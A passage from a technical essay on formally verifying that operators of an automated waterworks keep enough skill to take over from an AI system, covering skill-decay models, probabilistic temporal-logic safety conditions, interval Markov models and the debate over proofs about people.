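A model that fits the data used to set its numbers may still predict badly. Park and colleagues fitted their skill equation to mathematics scores from 15 countries in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. The equation has three constants and accounts for 94.6% of the variation in 102 scores. But they set the constants using those same scores, and they accept that such data can't establish a cause. A harder test would have been to set the constants using scores up to 2015 and then predict the 2018 and 2022 scores.

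The best test for takeover skills is to write down a prediction, take away the automation or the practice, and see what people can do. Something similar happened to pilots during the pandemic in 2020 and 2021, when airlines grounded much of their fleets and many crews went months without flying.

The forgetting rules in the earlier examples give very different predictions for a year without flying. Suppose 98 of every 100 pilots would have passed a simulator check before the grounding. When they return a year later, the pilot rate of 0.002 a month predicts that about 4 would fail, Tatel's average for accuracy predicts about 14, and the curve invented for the plant predicts about 21. Check results from a few hundred returning pilots would be enough to rule out at least one of these rules.

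To measure skill loss, an engineer needs the result of each returning pilot's first attempt, before any refresher training. If an airline retrained its pilots first and recorded only the final check, its records would not show the loss. They could still show how many sessions each pilot needed, which would test the model's relearning rate. The engineer would also have to find out which pilots never came back, since those who retired or changed careers may have differed from those who returned.

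A grounding tests only part of the model, because the pilots stopped flying altogether, while the crew of an automated plant still watches the process every day. Watching may preserve some of the ability to notice and diagnose faults, or people may learn to stop paying attention. Data from groundings can't show which effect occurs.

Planned withdrawals come closer to the situation the model describes. The Polish clinics already had days with and without AI. In a stronger version of their study, clinics would adopt the AI system on randomly assigned dates, so that those still waiting would show how much detection changed for other reasons. The doctors would also examine recordings in which experts had already marked every adenoma, so that changes in the patients could not affect the results. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work both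 with and without AI.

Forced withdrawals are less controlled but more realistic, because crews have little time to prepare. When a provider suspends an AI service, the model can be tested on the same day at every plant that relies on the service. Each plant needs to have saved the model's predictions of each crew's competence beforehand. Afterwards it needs to record who was on duty, when they last practised, how much notice they had and whether they kept the process within safe limits.

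Such records can easily overstate the crews' ability. A plant that shuts down because nobody dares to run it by hand may report no failed takeover, and a takeover may succeed only because a manager called in the best operator from home. If competence means the ability of the people on duty, both cases should count against the prediction, unless the case is a shutdown that the safety specification accepts as safe.

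Even a good set of records may be too small to test the model reliably. Suppose a hundred plants have 50 takeovers in total in a year, and the model predicts that crews will handle 90% of them, which means five failures. If the engineers reject the model after ten or more failures, they will wrongly reject a correct one only about 2% of the time. But if crews can really handle only 80% of takeovers, the engineers will still see fewer than ten failures 44% of the time, and will keep a model that predicts half the true failure rate.

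When a prediction fails, the engineers may well need to adjust the decay rate until the model matches the new results. Those results then become part of the data used for fitting, so the adjusted model needs another test on different data. Until it passes one, the model's range for the decay rate should include both the old rate and the new one.

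## Writing the safety condition and running the verifier

With numbers for skill decay, recovery and takeovers, an engineer can write the safety condition in a formal language and check it with a verifier. Existing tools can check machines together with their human operators. These tools model operators who may get tired or overloaded but don't forget how to do their job, so the tools must be changed first.

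### A drone operator who gets tired

*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) models a drone that photographs six places along a road network. The drone mostly flies itself, but a human operator points the camera and has the drone circle again if a picture is poor. At three of the places, the operator also chooses the next road.

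The researchers used a Markov decision process, a model in which someone chooses an action in each state and the next state follows with known probabilities. The operator's chance of taking a good picture depends on three things:

- Proficiency is the chance for a rested operator. In the baseline it is 0.9 when workload is low and 0.8 when it is high.
- Workload is low or high with equal probability.
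- Fatigue starts after a set number of pictures, such as 10, and multiplies both chances by a discount, such as 0.7.

With these values, a rested operator succeeds in 85% of attempts and a tired one in about 60%. A poor picture requires another circuit of 10 time units, so fatigue adds only about five units on average at each place, compared with the 60 units each stretch of road takes. This fits the researchers' finding that fatigue seemed to matter less than proficiency, and that the operator's choice of road mattered most.

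They found the best flight plans with PRISM, a model checker, which examines every state a model can reach. For a mission to three of the places, the fastest plan took about 400 time units and entered a danger zone 0.75 times on average. Avoiding the zones entirely took at least 1,040 time units. A waterworks owner could calculate in the same way how much risk each extra month of practice removes. The journal version, *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems* (2016), applies the approach to a detailed mission-planning case.

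Feng and colleagues had no data from real operators, so they made up numbers to match trends in earlier research. The bigger limitation for a model of skill loss is that proficiency never changes. An operator starts the next mission at 0.9 whether they have taken a thousand pictures or left the camera to software for a year.

Other operator models have the same gap. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) reviews such models, mainly from aviation. It lists six hidden states, which affect performance but are hard to measure directly: workload, trust, situational awareness, boredom, complacency and vigilance. Long-term skill is not among them. The closest things it covers are a curve for how situational awareness decays and a simulation of how people learn an air traffic control task. A limit on the risk of harm requires a model that can handle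 probabilities, and only one of the twelve entries in the survey's table of formal models can.

More recently, researchers including Huang and Vishnoi, and Park and colleagues, have modelled long-term skill, using proofs and simulations to study where it ends up. They did not build a verifier that checks proposed actions month by month, so an engineer has to combine this kind of modelling with work on verification.

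### Turning proficiency into a state variable

The drone model needs four changes to represent skill decay:

1. Replace the fixed proficiency of 0.9 with a variable g, which can take 49 values from 0.50 to 0.98 in steps of 0.01.
2. At the end of each month, lower g if software did the camera work and raise it if the operator did, using measured rates of forgetting and relearning.
3. Calculate the chance of a good picture from g, with reductions for high workload and fatigue.
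4. Let the plan choose who does the camera work, so that this choice affects g.

A model of a waterworks also needs a state for harm. The drone operator can always take another picture, so poor skill only causes delay. A crew that sets the wrong chlorine dose may not get a second attempt, so a failed takeover has to lead to a harm state that the safety specification limits.

Feng and colleagues' model has about 60,000 states. Adding a variable with 49 levels of proficiency would raise this to 2.9 million, well within the ten billion states they report PRISM can handle. But five skills with 49 levels each would give 17 trillion states, about 1,700 times that limit. Wang and Pinto found that the formal models they reviewed tend to run into this problem, called state explosion.

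### The condition in words and in logic

In words, the safety condition for the waterworks could be:

*During the next 30 days, the probability of a failed takeover must be at most 1%. On day 30, there must be at least a 99.9% chance that the crew's competence is 0.90 or more and that the plant has two or more experts.*

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest probabilistic computation tree logic as one language for safety specifications. In this logic, the condition is

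P≤0.01 [ F≤30 failed takeover ] and P≥0.999 [ F=30 (c ≥ 0.90 and e ≥ 2) ].

Here c is competence and e is the number of experts. P≤0.01 means that the event in the brackets has a probability of at most 0.01. F≤30 means "at some time in the next 30 days", and F=30 means "on day 30". If the crew needs several skills, the engineer adds a floor for each one inside the second pair of brackets.

The expert floor has to include a probability because an expert can resign at any time. If each expert leaves at a rate of 10% a year, a plant with two experts has a 98.3% chance of still having both after a month, so it fails the check. With three experts, the chance that at least two will remain is 99.98%. The plant therefore needs to start each month with a third expert in reserve.

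A single plan has to meet the whole condition. Feng and colleagues make the same point about drone missions with several objectives, where finding a good plan for each objective separately is not enough. At the waterworks, a month of automation might satisfy the harm limit and a month of practice might satisfy the competence floor, but there may still be no single plan that does both.

A floor also gives the AI system a target it can satisfy completely, unlike an instruction to make the crew as competent as possible. Dalrymple and colleagues want such specifications because they relieve the pressure to keep optimising. An AI system told to maximise competence could keep the operators in drills all day. With a floor, it gains nothing by raising competence above the required level.

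### Practice as an action

The plan can meet the floor only if it can schedule practice. At the waterworks, the AI system could run the plant while the operators watch, send them to a simulator, or let them run the plant by hand while it stands by. The model must specify each action's effect on competence, its risk of harm during the month, and the number of real cases it gives apprentices to learn from.

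Suppose a month of practice on the real plant also carries a risk of harm, equal to 4% × (1 − c), where c is the crew's competence at the start of the month. At a competence of 0.90 the risk is 0.4%, well within the 1% limit. At 0.74 it is 1.04%, and another month of automation carries a risk of at least 1.08%, so if the plant has no simulator, every available action exceeds the limit.

An engineer should want to know in advance when no safe plan exists. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) explains that a tool searching for a safe plan returns either a plan or evidence that none exists. It also shows how ordinary rules can conflict. Singapore's driving handbooks advise leaving a metre when passing a parked car and forbid crossing a double white line, so a car stopped in a narrow lane can make it impossible to obey both.

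Dalrymple and colleagues mention a "rulebook" for such conflicts in self-driving cars, which ranks the rules by priority. The waterworks could decide in advance to accept a risk slightly above 1% for one month if this restores the crew's skill. Otherwise someone will have to decide in a hurry, and the easiest choice will be to leave the AI system running.

Practice also needs places and instructors. Suppose twenty waterworks share a simulator that can take four crews a month, and each crew needs it every fifth month. That is just enough if the crews take turns, but a cheap plan will postpone practice as long as the check allows. If all twenty plants switch to automation on the same day, their crews will all need the simulator in the fifth month, and sixteen won't get it. To prevent this, the condition for day 30 could also require a booked place for any crew that will need practice next month.

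### Fast events and slow decay

A takeover may last ten minutes, while skill fades over months. Using a single clock for both causes errors even when the model tracks only one skill. Suppose competence starts at 0.98, and the model stores it in steps of 0.01 and updates it every day. Competence falls by less than 0.001 on the first day without practice, so rounding to the nearest step returns it to 0.98, and the crew never loses any skill. If the engineer rounds down instead, the crew loses 0.01 every day and falls below 0.90 on the ninth day, when this should take more than four months.

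The engineer can avoid this by using two models. A fast model follows a takeover minute by minute and treats the crew's skills as fixed. A slow model updates the skills once a month. With monthly steps, rounding down gives competences of 0.96, 0.94, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.88. The plan without practice then fails in the fifth month, as it does in the exact calculation.

The two models divide the proof into two parts:

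- In the fast model, the verifier proves that the monthly risk stays within 1% as long as every skill is at or above a stated minimum.
- In the slow model, the verifier proves that the plan keeps every skill at or above that minimum all month, and above its floor on the last day.

Once the plan fixes the month's practice schedule, the verifier can check each skill separately. Five skills then need five models of 49 states each, plus the fast model with perhaps 60,000 states, instead of one combined model with 17 trillion. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this general strategy, which computer scientists call compositional reasoning.

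The method makes the risk estimate more conservative. If the fast model assumes a competence of 0.90 all month, the estimated risk is 0.42%, although a freshly trained crew's true risk is 0.12%. The method also can't account for excellent handling that makes up for a crew's weak diagnosis.

It also depends on the assumption that more skill never increases the risk. This is usually reasonable, but a skilled crew might be confident enough to take control from an AI system that was right. The engineer can test the assumption by raising each skill in the fast model and checking that the risk doesn't rise.

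Finally, events in the fast model can affect the slow one. A real takeover gives the crew practice, and the slow model can safely leave this out because doing so only underestimates their skill. But a frightening takeover may also lead an experienced operator to resign, and the slow model has to include that possibility because leaving it out would make the plant look safer than it is.

### The price of caution

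So far, the plant's competence has followed a curve with a decay constant of 24 months. Suppose the evidence shows only that the constant is between 12 and 36 months. The crew's competence then falls to the floor of 0.90 after 2.2 to 6.6 months without practice. The verifier has to allow for the fastest decay, so it requires practice after every two months of automation.

| What the engineer knows | Months of automation before practice | Share of time in practice |
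| --- | --- | --- |
| The constant is 36 months | 6 | 14% |
| The constant is 24 months | 4 | 20% |
| The constant is 12 months | 2 | 33% |
| The constant is between 12 and 36 months | 2 | 33% |
| Competence could be anything from 0 to 1 | No plan passes | – |

If the constant is really 36 months, the plant practises more than twice as much as it needs to. The extra practice still helps, because the crew's competence then never falls below 0.95.

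In the last row, no plan passes because practice can't improve the worst case. The owner would have to find a way to shut down safely without people or give up the AI system.

Feng and colleagues found a similar penalty for their drone. They built a second version in which the operator could choose any road, with no probabilities assumed. They then looked for the plan that did best against the operator's worst choices. When the operator kept every choice of road, the mission took about 3,500 time units, compared with about 400 for the fastest plan in the probabilistic version. The comparison isn't exact, because the operator also chose the drone's angle of approach in the second version.

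They treated this second version as a game between the drone and the operator, and the waterworks model needs the same separation. An ordinary planning tool picks the best option wherever the model leaves a choice open. If the engineer leaves both the practice schedule and the decay constant open, the tool will choose a convenient schedule and a decay constant of 36 months, then report that the crew can go six months without practice. The plan should control only the schedule, and the verifier should assume the worst-case decay constant for the crew.

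### Interval models and new drill results

In an interval Markov model, the engineer gives each uncertain probability a lowest and a highest value, and the verifier uses whichever values give the worst result. To make that result less pessimistic, the engineer has to narrow the ranges, which this kind of model makes straightforward.

The plant's curve fits into this kind of model. Suppose a crew is either fit, with a competence of 0.98, or lapsed, with a competence of 0.50, and a fit crew has the same chance of lapsing in each month without practice. A 4.1% chance produces the curve with a constant of 24 months, and constants from 12 to 36 months correspond to chances from 8.0% down to 2.7%.

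The crew's expected competence stays at or above 0.90 as long as the crew has at least a five in six (≈ 0.83) chance of still being fit. At the highest lapse rate, this chance is 0.92² ≈ 0.85 after two months and 0.92³ ≈ 0.78 after three, so practice is again due after two months.

Suppose a group of plants tests 1,000 crews that were fit a month earlier and haven't practised since. The tests can tell a fit crew from a lapsed one, and 40 crews have lapsed. The 95% interval for the lapse rate is then 2.9% to 5.4%. At 5.4%, a crew can go three months before practice, which reduces the share of time in practice from a third to a quarter. To allow four months, the upper end has to fall below 4.5%. If 4% of crews kept lapsing, this would take more than 7,000 tests.

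Only the upper end of the range affects the schedule, so the plants should concentrate on finding out how fast the worst crews forget. Feng and colleagues propose a similar procedure for drone operators. They define an "admissible operating region" as the set of behaviours that a plan allows for. An analyst finds the part of this region that hurts the mission most, collects data on it, narrows the region if the data permit, and repeats.

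New results can also show that a range was too narrow. If 12% of crews lapse in the next round of tests, the engineer has to widen the range, even though some approved plans will then fail. If data could only narrow the range, the proof would slowly become less reliable.

The more ranges a model has, the more likely it is that at least one misses the true value. A model with a decay rate and a recovery rate for each of five skills has ten ranges. If each is a 95% interval and their errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one is wrong. To be 95% confident in all ten together, the engineer needs an interval of about 99.5% for each. These wider ranges mean that people must practise more often.

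### How a plant can pass and still lose its skills

A plant can meet its competence floor in the model without meeting it in practice. Suppose the plan schedules 20 hours of manual running a month, and the model raises competence as if operators had done all 20. On busy shifts, the operators leave the AI system on but record the hours as manual. The verifier keeps passing the plan because the model uses the scheduled hours rather than the hours operators actually ran the plant manually.

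One sign of this is that recorded practice rises while first-attempt drill results stay the same or get worse. Another is that a crew does well in its own plant's drills but badly in an outsider's drills. The model should count practice only if the control system's logs show that a person was running the plant.

Operators can also practise sincerely but only on easy cases. Suppose 80% of takeovers are easy and 20% are hard. If a crew handles 99% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones, its competence is 0.902, which is just above the floor. The crew would still fail nearly half the hard takeovers, and those failures may be the ones that poison people. The owner can detect one-sided practice by comparing the practice log with the list of takeovers, and prevent it by setting a separate floor for hard cases.

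Managers may lower the floor itself, because a failed check costs money and the person who pays may also be able to change the specification. Reducing the floor from 0.90 to 0.89 is easy to defend because it raises the limit on the five-year risk by only about two percentage points, but ten such reductions raise the limit from 22% to 39%.

A change to the floor soon after a failed check is a warning sign if there is no new evidence about takeovers or harm. The plant could require a regulator's approval for any reduction and include the new five-year risk in every request. It should also narrow unnecessarily wide ranges, because managers who see many checks fail for lack of data will start to treat failures as false alarms.

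Several AI systems can also erode the skills of the same staff. In the earlier example, people at the waterworks handled 60 cases a year and needed at least 18 to train enough experts. Suppose the owner buys three AI systems from different companies, one each for dosing, pumping and finding leaks, and each takes over 15 cases. Each company's verifier models only that company's system, so it calculates that 45 cases remain for people and passes the system. Together, the three systems leave 15 cases, which is too few.

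The three systems may also fail in the same outage, leaving one crew with three takeovers at once. The engineer can't infer how well the crew would handle all three together from how well it handles each one alone. Similarly, Wang and Pinto point out that researchers usually have to measure workload again for each combination of tasks, because they can't reliably calculate it from measurements of the separate tasks.

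The warning sign is that several systems list the same operators as fallback staff. The plant needs one shared record of people's skills and remaining work, and each verifier has to check its plan against that record, including the work other systems have already taken over.

### The dispute over proofs about people

Some critics doubt that anyone can prove much about a system that contains people. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. For example, engineers formally verified that bugs would not make the Perseverance Mars lander's software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis Dickson cites, only about a fifth of the risk came from software.

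Dickson doubts that engineers could precisely model social systems as well as physical and digital ones. A detailed model of people would also need detailed starting data, which seem out of reach. Google scientists spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

This objection is strong against any attempt to predict what an operator will think or do. But a competence floor requires only a lower limit on how often the crew succeeds, which engineers can get from drills without a map of anyone's brain. Proving a limit is also often easier than predicting exact behaviour. For example, one can prove without calculating a freely swinging pendulum's path that it never rises above its starting height.

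However, the pendulum obeys a law of physics, and no known law limits how fast a crew can lose its competence. Half the operators could catch flu tomorrow or resign together after a pay dispute. Any range narrow enough to let a plan pass therefore leaves out some things that could happen. I think this is the critics' best argument, and better data can't fully answer it.

Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes, and concludes that such guarantees would need continuous inspection. The problem is harder for a crew, because its members change from shift to shift and a proof about six named operators does not cover a replacement.

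A reader's reply to Dickson calls parts of the essay a straw man. The reader accepts some of Dickson's criticism of Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who made stronger claims about provable safety, but objects that Dickson treats the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues as much the same. For example, Dickson argues that proving DNA safe would require simulating entire human bodies for years. The reader replies that the proposal was to check narrower questions, such as whether a DNA synthesiser can make certain known pathogens.

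The reply is fair, and a competence floor is also a narrow question, but the reply doesn't settle whether proofs about people are worth having. That's because the reader's examples are machines, and the owner of a waterworks can't design its operators the way a designer can restrict what a machine does.

The two sides disagree less on this than they seem to. Dickson accepts that engineers may obtain guarantees about rough approximations of an AI system's behaviour over short periods. A monthly check with wide ranges gives a guarantee of that kind. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, who work on formal verification, also say its guarantees apply to the model, not the actual system. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes the method and favours trying a range of approaches to AI safety, but complains that many papers substantially over-claim.

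The waterworks can avoid overclaiming by making its guarantee conditional: if the crew forgets no faster than the stated rate, completes its practice and still has enough experts, the risk of a failed takeover this month is at most 1%. Feng and colleagues describe a way to write such specifications that pairs assumptions about the operator with guarantees about the mission.

A conditional guarantee is useful because people can check whether its conditions still hold. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring for this, which the waterworks could apply to its duty roster, practice logs and drill results. If half the crew called in sick, the monitor would show that the guarantee no longer applied, and the owner could bring in operators from another plant before anything went wrong.

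Writing the conditions down can help even if the proof fails. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues note that thinking formally about a design is often more useful than obtaining a guarantee. A failed check can also produce a counterexample, a sequence of events that breaks the specification. For the waterworks, this might be an expert resigning in the second week and the chlorine sensor drifting in the third. A manager can judge whether that sequence is plausible without understanding the logic.

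The conditions also limit how much a better proof can achieve. Suppose they hold in 95% of months, and the risk of harm in those months is at most 1%. If nobody knows how dangerous the other months are, the overall risk could be as high as 6%. Tightening the proven limit from 1% to one in a million would only reduce this to 5%, so the plant would gain more by making the conditions hold more often.
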